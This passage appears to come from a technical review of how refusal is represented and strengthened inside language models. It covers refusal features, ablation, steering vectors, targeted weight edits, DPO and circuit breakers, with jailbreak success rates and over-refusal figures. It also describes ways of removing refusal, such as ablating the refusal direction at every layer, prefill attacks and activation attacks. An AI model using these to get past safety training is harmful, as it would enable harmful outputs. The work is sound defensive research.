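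In Llama, 77 of the 110 features in these sets were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which the intervention overcame refusal fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Removing the inactive features should have made no difference, so they concluded that these features switch on once the others are gone and help restore refusal.

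They then checked where the features switched on. In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. This is an odd place for a refusal signal, because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first token can't depend on a request that comes later. The features that switched on there were therefore responding to the edit rather than to the harm in the request.

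The features can still influence refusal, because information from the first token reaches later ones. When the researchers forced these features to high values at the opening marker in Gemma, the model called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. In Llama, the same test produced only garbled replies containing "no". The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can still refuse after a few refusal features are removed, but weaker evidence that it detects the loss and rebuilds the signal.

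This kind of redundancy helps a defender against an attacker who removes signals at one site. An attacker can get around it by removing the refusal direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, because this also removes whatever later layers write back along that direction. Such an attack doesn't need the strongest layer, as the replication that skipped layer 12 showed.

### The dose objection

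In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair is an artefact of how researchers ablate. To delete an activation, a researcher has to set it to some value, and that value may be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than removing its signal.

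The dose puts a number on this:

dose = (v − m) / h

where v is the value the researcher sets, m is the midpoint between the two normal readings and h is half the difference between them. For the true statement, 6 is a dose of +1, 4 is 0, 2 is −1 and setting the neuron to 0 is −2. If the readings were 6 and 5 instead, setting the neuron to 0 would be a dose of −11. Replacing an activation with its average is safer, but in Ahmad and colleagues' data even that reached doses as large as 5.1 in size.

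The researchers tested the idea on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, asking each to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons through a range of doses and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. If a component switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump, but if it always pushes against the main neurons, its contribution should change steadily with the dose.

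Of the 81 components, 68 changed steadily, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. They are already active in the intact model, and an ablation only releases them, as in anti-erasure. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well, but joining the neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the results support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. The response levelled off beyond the normal range of activations.

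In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads counteracted earlier changes, including five of seven backup name movers. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had by far the strongest counteracting effect.

This weakens the idea that some parts of a model stay inactive until another part breaks, which is the usual reading of backup heads and the Hydra effect. It also makes the percentages less meaningful, because each kind of ablation disturbs the model by a different amount. That may be one reason removing the same three name movers caused a 5% drop in one study and an 11% drop in another. It could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since they took replacement values from random text.

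Even if the objection is right, removing a component often does much less damage than its direct effect suggests. The results on copy suppression fit the objection well, and those on neighbouring layers that oppose each other came mostly from unedited models. Gong and colleagues also tested whether any equally strong ablation would expose the backup heads. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage, size of disturbance and depth, their score for finding the backups dropped from 0.94 to 0.40. The strength of the ablation therefore can't explain the backups by itself, though counterweights tied specifically to the name movers still could.

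The objection remains a conjecture for refusal, because Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false verdicts and the name task. They also accept that some components may really be dormant until an ablation. The refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found are candidates for such dormant components, but a sparse autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so a feature that rose smoothly from just below the cut-off would look as if it had switched on.

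Counterweights would be easier for a developer to deal with than dormant backups, because a counterweight's response to a small edit roughly predicts its response to a larger one, as long as activations stay in the normal range.

### Checks when an edit fails

If a model still complies after a developer adds a refusal vector, later layers may have cancelled the vector, it may have been too weak from the start, or it may have broken the model. In the toy model, where refusal needs 2 units, the three cases could look like this:

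| Explanation | Units right after the edit | Units at the last layer | With the opposing layers frozen | Replies to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, no refusal | Normal |
| Cancelled later | 3 | 1.5 | 3, refusal | Normal |
| Broke the model | 12 | Could be anything | Tells little | Garbled or wrong |

The first check is to measure the signal along the refusal direction at every layer after the edited one, both with and without the edit. Comparing the two runs shows whether the signal shrinks and where.

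The developer can test whether the shrinkage matters by freezing the suspect layers. This means recording what they write on the same prompt without the edit, then holding them to those values while running the edited model. If refusal now appears, the layers were cancelling the edit. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, freezing the backup heads sharply reduced the margin for the right name. Freezing the LayerNorm factor separately shows how much of the effect comes from rescaling. It is better not to freeze every later layer, because some may be needed to turn the signal into a refusal.

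Testing a change at several strengths shows how its effect varies. A sensible unit of strength is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, since a change of about that size stays close to what real prompts produce. A random vector of the same size is a useful control, since even that restored some refusals in Kwon's study. For removals, Rushing and Nanda recommend against setting activations to zero, which tends to distort the length of the residual stream vector the most.

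Harmless prompts reveal a broken model, provided someone reads the replies.

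## Strengthening refusal at one layer, at several layers or in the weights

Once a developer has a shortlist of layers, the simplest way to strengthen refusal is steering. At the chosen layer, the system replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + αs

where s is the steering vector, often the refusal direction, and α is the strength. Besides the layer, the developer chooses α, the tokens that receive the vector, and whether to steer every request or only suspicious ones.

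Values of α from different studies are hard to compare because they multiply vectors of different lengths. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scaled α to the length of the residual stream vector, so α = 2 adds a vector twice that length. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) added vectors of length 1 with α = 1, which is probably a small change.

Adding the vector more strongly or more often doesn't always make a model safer. Li and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and added the vector once, at the end of the prompt. Strengths below 2.0 had little effect, and 2.5 worked less well than 2.0. At 2.0, the share of unsafe outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 60% to 15%, but repeating the addition over the first eight output tokens raised the share to 70%. In the 7B version, eight additions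 seemed to work better than one, leaving 15% of outputs unsafe instead of 40%. But when the researchers read the outputs produced with eight additions, they found repetitive and off-topic text, which an automated judge can mistake for safe behaviour.

Steering every request also does more damage than steering selected ones. Li and colleagues had one vector for each of 20 safety principles and added only those whose principle seemed at risk. When they instead added all 20 to every prompt, the improvement in the 1.5B model fell from 45 percentage points to 5.

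Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, built a conditional method called CAM-Steer. At the last token of the prompt, it compares the stream with average activations on safe and unsafe prompts, separately for seven kinds of harm such as fraud and violence. If the stream looks unsafe, CAM-Steer combines the safety directions for the relevant kinds and rotates the stream towards the result:

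h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the stream, z is its direction, and d is the combined safety direction (taken at right angles to z). The angle θ grows with the estimated risk. For example, rotating the stream (4, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (3.46, 2), which still has length 4. Adding (0, 2) instead would give (4, 2) and lengthen the stream to 4.47.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAM-Steer raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 72.4% to 92.7%. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means to every request, raised it to 87.1%. On innocent questions that sound alarming, CAA scored 85% and CAM-Steer scored 96%. CAM-Steer's rotation probably contributes little. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an addition that moved the stream equally far, safety fell by at most 2.4 points in the three models they tested.

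### How a steering vector takes effect

A steering vector changes the reply through the layers that process it. Each attention head in those layers uses the residual stream to compute scores, which determine which earlier tokens it copies from, and values, which determine what it copies. *What Drives Representation Steering?* separated the two effects by steering a model while keeping either the scores or the values as they were without steering.

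The researchers steered three models in both directions, towards refusing harmless requests and towards answering harmful ones. Freezing the attention scores at every layer lowered the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points, while freezing the values lowered it by 64 points. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, subtracting the refusal vector made the model answer 80% of harmful requests. It still answered 74% with the scores frozen, but only 6% with the values frozen. Blocking the MLPs' direct access to the vector lowered the success rate by 45 points.

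Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a head gives the earlier tokens weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which always sum to 1, and multiplies what it reads by a matrix W. If every token's stream contains the same extra vector αs, the head's output is

Σ aⱼW(hⱼ + αs) = Σ aⱼWhⱼ + αWs

The added term, αWs, is the same whichever tokens the head attends to, apart from a slight rescaling by normalisation. A vector added at every token therefore doesn't need to redirect attention to have an effect. But methods like CAM-Steer edit a single token, so a head copies the change only to the extent that it attends to that token.

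About 10% of the connections between components from the steered layer onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. Vectors computed in three different ways worked through largely the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. So at a given layer, how the vector is computed may matter less than it seems. The researchers steered only one layer per model, so their results don't show whether a vector added at another layer would work through the same connections.

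### Layer sweeps that disagree

Three recent sweeps point to different layers:

| Study | Intervention | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Conditional rotation at the last prompt token | Qwen3-8B | Safer than no steering at every layer tested |
| Li and colleagues | Conditional addition, once, at the end of the prompt | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | Layer 27 best or tied for best among 7, 14, 21 and 27 |
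| Guan and colleagues | Flow steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 8 better than 16, until fine-tuning |

Flow steering trains a small network to move activations from those typical of unsafe replies towards those typical of safe ones.

Wang and colleagues used a lenient test, since a layer only had to beat the unsteered model, which already handled 86.4% of harmful requests safely. Their edits to Qwen3-8B were also drastic, with a maximum rotation of 120° to 150° depending on the kind of harm. A 150° rotation nearly reverses the residual stream, and an edit that overwrites most of a token's information may well work at any depth. The limit for Llama-3.1-8B was 45° or less, but the layer sweep didn't include that model. The sweep also didn't measure how steering at each layer affected harmless prompts.

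The position of layer 27 suggests a simple explanation for its result. These models have 28 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 27 is the last, and the stream is then only converted into word scores. A single edit there, at the end of the prompt, can directly change only the first token of the output, and any later differences must follow from that token. This could still be enough to trigger a refusal, but a prefill attack would bypass it.

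Li and colleagues also used only 20 prompts per condition in the sweep, so the slight harm they found at layer 7 of the smaller model amounts to one prompt. The sweep somewhat favoured layer 27, because they tested every layer at the strength that had worked best there.

In the sweep by Guan and colleagues, flow steering at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B gave an attack success rate of 26.6% and an over-refusal rate of 12.0%. At layer 16, the figures were 35.6% and 23.0%. They then trained both versions on the full dataset and tested them with AIM, a role-play jailbreak. Layer 8 again had the lower attack success rate, at 7.7% against 15.3% for layer 16.

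The order reversed after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary, harmless instructions and applied the old steering unchanged. AIM succeeded 71.2% of the time with steering at layer 8 and 9.9% with steering at layer 16. Without steering, it succeeded 39.3% of the time on the fine-tuned model, so the old steering at layer 8 was worse than none.

The same study helps to answer whether the model, the method or the measure explains such disagreements, because it varies each of them separately:

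- **Model.** Flow steering halfway through Llama-3.1-8B lowered attack success from 38.5% to 35.6%. Halfway through Qwen2.5-14B, at the same strength, it raised attack success from 32.0% to 37.6%.
- **Method.** At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, where flow steering helped slightly, CAA raised attack success from 38.8% to 45.6%.
- **Measure.** Layer 8 beats layer 16 before fine-tuning and loses badly afterwards.

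The best layer for an intervention depends on the model, the method and the test, and some of the differences are large. A developer who takes a layer number from a paper should expect it to hold only for a similar model and method, and only on the same test.

### Steering several layers at once

One reason to push at many layers is that later layers may cancel part of a push at a single layer. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with pushing at many layers.

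Vectors added at several layers can interfere with each other, because the directions that represent a concept at different layers may point different ways and the residual stream sums them. Two vectors of length 3 add up to a vector of length 6 if they are parallel and about 4.2 if they are at right angles, and they cancel if they are opposed.

Even when the vectors at different layers are well aligned, adding them all can push too hard. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 units at both layer 10 and layer 11. Adding 4 units at layer 10 moves a harmless prompt all the way to the harmful average, and most of that change is still in the stream at layer 11, so adding another 4 units there would overshoot. The difference measured at layer 11 already includes what layer 10 passed on, so a developer who adds the full difference at each layer counts the same signal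 many times.

CircuitSteer deals with interference by choosing features that line up. It uses ready-made sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B, and selects features in these steps:

1. It links a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
2. It counts how often each link appears on prompts that show the target behaviour and subtracts how often it appears on contrasting prompts.
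3. It keeps the 30 links with the largest differences.
4. At each layer, it averages the directions of the features that remain and uses the result as the steering vector, with one strength for all layers.

In Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The threshold of 0.10 therefore excludes nearly all chance matches.

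Saadatinia and colleagues compared how well CircuitSteer and eight baselines reduced toxicity, anger and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) in two models. They tested toxicity on two datasets, which made eight settings across the two models. A method passed a setting if it reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept the perplexity of its text (a measure of how improbable the text is) between 0.01 and 1.5 times the original.

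| Method | What it does | Settings passed | Settings with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitSteer | Steers aligned features at four or five layers | 8 | 3 |
| SAE-SSV | Steers sparse features at one middle layer | 6 | 0 |
| ITI | Pushes 20 attention heads | 5 | 4 |
| CAA, one layer | Adds a difference in means | 5 | 0 |
| CAA, several layers | Does the same at the last three layers | 5 | 0 |
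| Prompt | Adds an instruction | 4 | 0 |
| RepE | Adds directions from a linear reading of activations | 3 | 1 |
| SpARE | Steers sparse features at one middle layer | 3 | 0 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to activations | 1 | 0 |

CircuitSteer is the most dependable method here, but ITI often had a stronger effect where it passed. The lower limit on perplexity, a hundredth of the original, is very lenient, since text with perplexity that low is likely to be extremely repetitive.

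It is less clear that alignment and multiple layers made the difference. In Llama, a one-layer version of CircuitSteer reduced sycophancy by 0.193 with almost no change in perplexity, while the full version reduced it by 0.128 and raised perplexity by half. In Gemma, dropping the alignment rule slightly improved the result on toxicity. The full method was clearly necessary only for sycophancy in Gemma, where every reduced version failed. Better support comes from running CAA at the same layers as CircuitSteer. This had no extra effect and ruined the text, which suggests that adding layers without choosing the vectors carefully doesn't help.

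In the only test on refusal, CircuitSteer lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 89% to 0%, while CAA at one layer barely changed it. A safety developer wants to raise that rate, but no one has tested whether CircuitSteer can do this equally well.

Steering one layer can also work better than steering all of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. They identified the sparse features that the jailbreak changed and shifted them back at one layer, near the middle of the network or somewhat later. In four models, this gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and staying useful than Linear-AcT, which adjusts activations at every layer. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the number of layers may not explain the result.

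### Moving a fixed change into the weights

Some runtime interventions can become part of the weights without any training. The method of Assogba and colleagues shows how simple they can be underneath. Their system encodes the stream h as sparse features z, adds a fixed shift αΔ to the selected features and decodes the result. It also adds back the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the decoder computes Dz + b, the edited stream is

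D(z + αΔ) + b + [h − (Dz + b)] = h + αDΔ

Every term that depends on the prompt cancels except h, so the system can skip the autoencoder and add one precomputed vector, αDΔ. A layer can add this vector through a bias, a fixed term in its output. Some models, including Llama, normally have no bias at that point, so the developer would have to add one.

A fixed linear change can go into the existing matrices. Suppose a developer wants to strengthen whatever the model writes along some direction, represented by a unit vector û. For a vector w, the change is

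Mw = w + c(û · w)û

which multiplies the part of w along û by 1 + c and leaves the rest alone. If a component writes Wx to the stream, replacing its matrix W with MW makes it write MWx. The stream is the sum of everything written to it, and M is linear, so changing each contribution changes the total in the same way:

Mw₁ + Mw₂ + … = M(w₁ + w₂ + …)

If û = (0, 1, 0) and c = 0.5, two components that wrote (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) now write (1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3), and their sum goes from (1, 4, 3) to (1, 6, 3). To match the runtime version exactly, the developer has to change everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings and any biases.

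This only works for changes that are the same for every prompt. CAM-Steer's angle depends on the request, so a fixed matrix can't reproduce the way it leaves harmless prompts alone. Folding an always-on vector into the weights removes the need for a hook, but the model still over-refuses. A developer has to train the weights to get a selective change.

### Training only a refusal circuit

Kasliwal and colleagues trained a model to refuse by updating a small set of weights in every layer. To choose the weights, they scored parts of each MLP's output matrix by their influence on whether the model's first word looked like the start of a refusal or of a compliant answer. They then kept the top-scoring fraction in each layer.

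Next they fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse (θ⁺) and one to comply (θ⁻), updating only the selected weights. The final model is

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original. The subtraction should cancel whatever both copies learned from the prompts and leave mostly the difference between refusing and complying.

On requests about crime to Llama-3.2-3B, restricting the update made a large difference:

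| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Always-on steering | 75.2% | 47.2% |
| Conditional steering | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Unrestricted weight edit | 80.8% | 37.4% |
| Circuit-restricted weight edit | 80.4% | 1.8% |

In this setting, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 61.7% to 55.7%, the largest loss of capability that Kasliwal and colleagues reported. In the other settings where they measured it, the loss was at most 2.2 points.

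Across five kinds of harm, the six models with the restricted edit refused 1.0% to 10.6% of harmless requests. The edit worked less well for legal advice, where the models refused 24% to 53% of the requests they were supposed to refuse. Conditional steering was erratic but sometimes better. With steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmful requests than with the weight edit for four of the five kinds of harm, and over-refusal stayed below 3% throughout.

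To check whether training had to target the circuit to produce refusals, Kasliwal and colleagues also trained the lowest-scoring parts of the model. In Gemma-3-4B, this produced more refusals of harmful requests than training the circuit did for four of the five kinds of harm, but also many more refusals of harmless requests. On legal advice, for example, the model refused 82.0% of harmful and 37.6% of harmless requests, compared with 24.4% and 2.8% when the circuit was trained. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the lowest-scoring parts had little effect on refusals of requests for sexual content but raised refusal of crime requests to 91.2%. The location of the edit seems to affect how selective it is more than whether it can cause refusal, but even that is uncertain because the two versions refused such different shares of harmful requests.

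The harmless prompts were also easy, as the unmodified models refused at most 1.4% of them. The models in the study by Guan and colleagues refused about 20% of a set designed to sound alarming. The main experiments used one random seed and did not include jailbreaks or later fine-tuning.

### Preference training against steering

Guan and colleagues did test jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They compared DPO (direct preference optimisation) with three steering methods: CAA, flow steering, and probe steering, which takes its vector from a linear classifier. All four methods learned from the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. DPO trains the weights to make the safe reply in each pair more likely, relative to the unsafe one, than it was in the original model. They used it to train LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP matrices, then merged the adapters into the model. Each steering method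 acted at one layer.

The researchers attacked three models with AIM and with refusal suppression, which instructs the model not to use the usual phrases of refusal. Then they fine-tuned each model on 20,000 harmless instructions and repeated the tests, without rerunning DPO or recomputing the steering. The table gives averages over the three models before and after fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Method | AIM success | Refusal-suppression success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
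|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 | 65.9 → 66.1 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 | 65.3 → 66.6 |
| CAA | 40.7 → 73.9 | 29.1 → 39.8 | 21.7 → 16.4 | 66.3 → 65.9 |
| Probe steering | 40.9 → 73.5 | 28.9 → 39.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| Flow steering | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 | 61.6 → 60.0 |

On average, fine-tuning weakened DPO most under AIM, but DPO was still the safest method afterward. Results varied widely between models. With DPO, fine-tuning raised AIM's success rate from 0.0% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.7% to 86.9% in Qwen2.5-14B. Without DPO, the rate in Qwen2.5-14B rose almost as much, from 23.3% to 96.2%.

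Flow steering gave some protection but had the highest over-refusal rate and lowered the MMLU score by about four points. It did best when data was scarce. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched or beat DPO in some tests with small, carefully filtered training sets, while DPO kept improving as the sets grew.

CAA and probe steering did almost nothing, which probably reflects this set-up more than steering in general. The vectors had length 1 and the strength was 1. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, a CAA strength of 4 raised attack success from 38.8% to 61.8% and cut over-refusal from 11.5% to 2.0%, so the vector was pushing the model towards compliance. Guan and colleagues had computed it from the ends of safe and unsafe replies, whereas the usual refusal direction is computed from harmful and harmless prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CAA made the same model much safer. DPO beat these versions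 of steering, but a well-tuned refusal vector could have come closer.

Guan and colleagues also used activations to repair damage from fine-tuning. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, scored each finished reply, and the system replaced flagged replies with a refusal. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with DPO, this cut average attack success over the two jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. With flow steering, attack success fell from 63.9% to 5.6%. Asking the model to rewrite flagged replies worked equally well for DPO in this model but was less reliable in others. Increasing the strength of flow steering after the probe flagged a reply sometimes worsened the results.

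A probe adds almost no computation if it reads activations that the model has already computed. But in this experiment it read layer 48 of a separate model, Qwen2.5-32B, so the system had to run every reply through that larger model first. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the probe.

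## Training circuit breakers into the middle layers

DPO and refusal vectors both make a model more likely to decline a harmful request. If an attacker gets past the refusal, for example by writing the first words of the reply, the model can usually still write the rest. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers for this situation. Their main method, representation rerouting, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. The reply then tends to turn into gibberish. Because the training targets the harmful text itself rather than any particular way of asking for it, the researchers expected it to work against attacks not used in training.

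### Two datasets and two losses

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They dropped examples worded too similarly to the HarmBench requests they later used for testing. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, including ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and questions from the XSTest test set that sound alarming but are harmless.

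Zou's team made two adjustments for Llama-3 because it already refuses most harmful requests. A harmful request may trigger refusal activations even when a harmful answer follows it in the training text, and training would then reroute the wrong activations. The team therefore included harmful answers without the requests. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve the model's existing refusals.

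Each training step compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that has LoRA adapters. Let a be the original model's activation at a target layer on some harmful text, and a′ the new model's activation at the same place. The rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(a, a′)), where cos(a, a′) = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

If a is (3, 4) and a′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the loss is 0.96. If a′ is (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. If a′ is (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, but the loss is still 0 because a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Without the ReLU, training would push the new activation to point exactly opposite the original. That would be a poor result, since a reversed vector still carries the original information with its sign flipped.

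This loss doesn't specify where the activation should go. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to any given vector. RMU, a forerunner of rerouting, instead pushes the activation towards one fixed random vector. The cosine also doesn't depend on length, so (40, −30) scores the same as (4, −3).

On retain text, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations, L_r = ‖a − a′‖. The total is

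L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

where t is the current step, T is the number of steps and α sets the overall scale. For Llama-3, T was 150 and α was 10:

| Step | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 8.33 | 1.67 |
| 75 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 150 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At the start the adapters have changed almost nothing, so the retained text needs little protection. The retaining weight rises to equal the rerouting weight only at the last step. Each term's influence also depends on its size, and the cosine can't exceed 1 while the distance has no upper limit. With a cosine of 0.4 and a distance of 2 at step 75, rerouting contributes 7.5 × 0.4 = 3 to the loss and retaining contributes 2.5 × 2 = 5. For Mistral-7B, α was 5, which halves every weight in the table. Training either model took 20 minutes on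 one GPU.

### Layers 10 and 20

The two text models have 32 layers each, so the target layers, 10 and 20, are about a third and five-eighths of the way through. Every linear layer within layers 0 to 20 has an adapter. The adapters in layers 0 to 10 can affect the measurements at both target layers, while those in layers 11 to 20 affect only the one at layer 20. The last 11 layers keep their original weights but receive activations unlike any they handled before, which probably explains much of the gibberish.

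Zou and colleagues used a much narrower site in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which attaches an image encoder to a Mistral language model. They froze the encoder, measured the loss only at layer 16 and put adapters in layers 14 to 16. Then they altered image pixels to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. On 133 harmful pairs of text and image, this attack succeeded 91.0% of the time before rerouting and 14.3% after. With unaltered images, the rate fell from 77.4% to 2.3%. Three adapted layers can evidently be enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether this placement is better than the wider one, because the model, the training data and the attack all differ.

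No published comparison of layers supports choosing layer 10 over layer 14, or the reverse. The ablations in the original work vary the data and the loss, not the layer. On Llama-3, adding harmful answers with their requests removed to the training data lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but reduced capability somewhat. RMU's loss failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, it gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10 (7.1 against 7.5). These results favor the cosine loss and the fuller dataset.

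Plots of the activations don't settle the question either. Zou's team forced Llama-3 to begin a reply with the opening of drug-making instructions, then compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The two sets of activations were similar at layer 5, but from layer 10 onwards their cosine similarity changed sharply, before the model had written a word of its own. The activations' norms often grew much larger too, although the training doesn't reward this. In one Mistral example that disguised the name of the drug, the activations changed only after the model had started writing.

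So the training produces the change its loss rewards, starting at the first target layer. A model with targets at layers 6 and 16 would presumably change from around layer 6. In the plots, layer 5 barely changed even though the adapters start at layer 0, so the earliest adapters may contribute little. This evidence comes from only a handful of prompts.

### Results by attack

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench requests. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, and they checked its judgements by hand. The table gives attack success in per cent, before and after rerouting:

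| Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 → 6.8 | 8.3 → 0.0 |
| AutoDAN, automated jailbreak search | 93.4 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 0.0 |
| TAP-T, jailbreaks found on another model | 85.8 → 17.5 | 17.4 → 2.1 |
| PAIR, another model rewrites the request | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| GCG, optimised suffix | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
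| Translation into six languages | 34.1 → 7.3 | 19.3 → 3.5 |
| Prefilled reply | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Manipulated activations | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

The drop under prefilling is the most informative, since ordinary refusal does so little to stop this attack. Capability barely declined, with MT-Bench scores falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The method also worked for agents. When an attacker forced Llama-3 to start its reply with a tool call, the method cut harmful calls from 82% to 14%.

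On Mistral, PAIR succeeded more often after rerouting than any other attack, including attacks on embeddings and activations. PAIR needs only prompts, while those attacks need far more access to the model. A rewritten request may lead to an answer that differs from the training examples in content as well as wording, and the rerouting may then be weaker. Zou and colleagues did find that protection depends on the kind of harm in the training set. A model trained only on cybercrime generalised less well to other harms than one trained on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities.

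Some of the attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The prefilled openings were generic, and the researchers note that openings specific to the request can work better. The attack on activations always acted on the same ten layers (12 to 21 in a 32-layer model), with one fixed strength for each model. It therefore began after the first target layer, and nobody adjusted it to the defence. An attacker who can draw many replies to the same request would also succeed more often than these rates suggest.

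### The cost for harmless requests

On 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations, rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. The increase is much larger on harder test sets. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside check done days after the models' release, found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

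XSTest would have missed this over-refusal, because its prompts were in the retain set. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the released Llama-3 circuit breaker on XSTest. It answered 85.8% of the prompts, about the same as the original model's 85.1%. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 92.0% to 52.4%. When they trained circuit breakers again with their own data and settings, the model answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The method therefore doesn't always cause over-refusal on that scale, but a developer has to test for it on prompts that weren't used in training.

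Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, tackled the problem with more data and a third loss. They added up to 500 harmless prompts that sound alarming, with helpful answers, to the retain set. The new loss pushes the model's activations on refusals to right angles with its original activations on those harmless prompts, so that the two are harder to confuse. On Llama-3, they averaged refusals over four sets of harmless prompts:

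| Model | Harmless prompts refused | ActorAttack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| With extra harmless data | 19.8% | 15.0% |
| With extra data and the third loss | 14.8% | 16.5% |

ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The extra data accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement against this attack. Part of that gain may not generalise, since the added prompts came from the same source as one of the four test sets. All three trained models also learned from examples of multi-turn attacks. ActorAttack succeeded 36.5% of the time against circuit breakers trained only on single-turn examples.

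### Layer choices in later methods

X-Boundary follows the original method in where it applies the loss and the adapters. Lu and colleagues measured the loss at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 and put adapters in layers 0 to 40. Their models had between 28 and 48 layers, so in the smaller ones they presumably used only the listed layers that exist. In their ablations they varied the data and the loss, as the original work did.

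Lu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with the same architecture as Llama-3-8B. Ordinary circuit breakers barely affected it, lowering the success rate of plain HarmBench requests from 55.4% to 52.8%. X-Boundary, their own method, lowered it to 13.3% with the same target layers, so the choice of layers can't have been the obstacle. They suggest that reasoning models represent harm differently and that X-Boundary is easier to train.

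Yousefpour and colleagues did compare layers, for a related method called RepBend. It also trains LoRA adapters, but its loss has four parts:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − βC + γK

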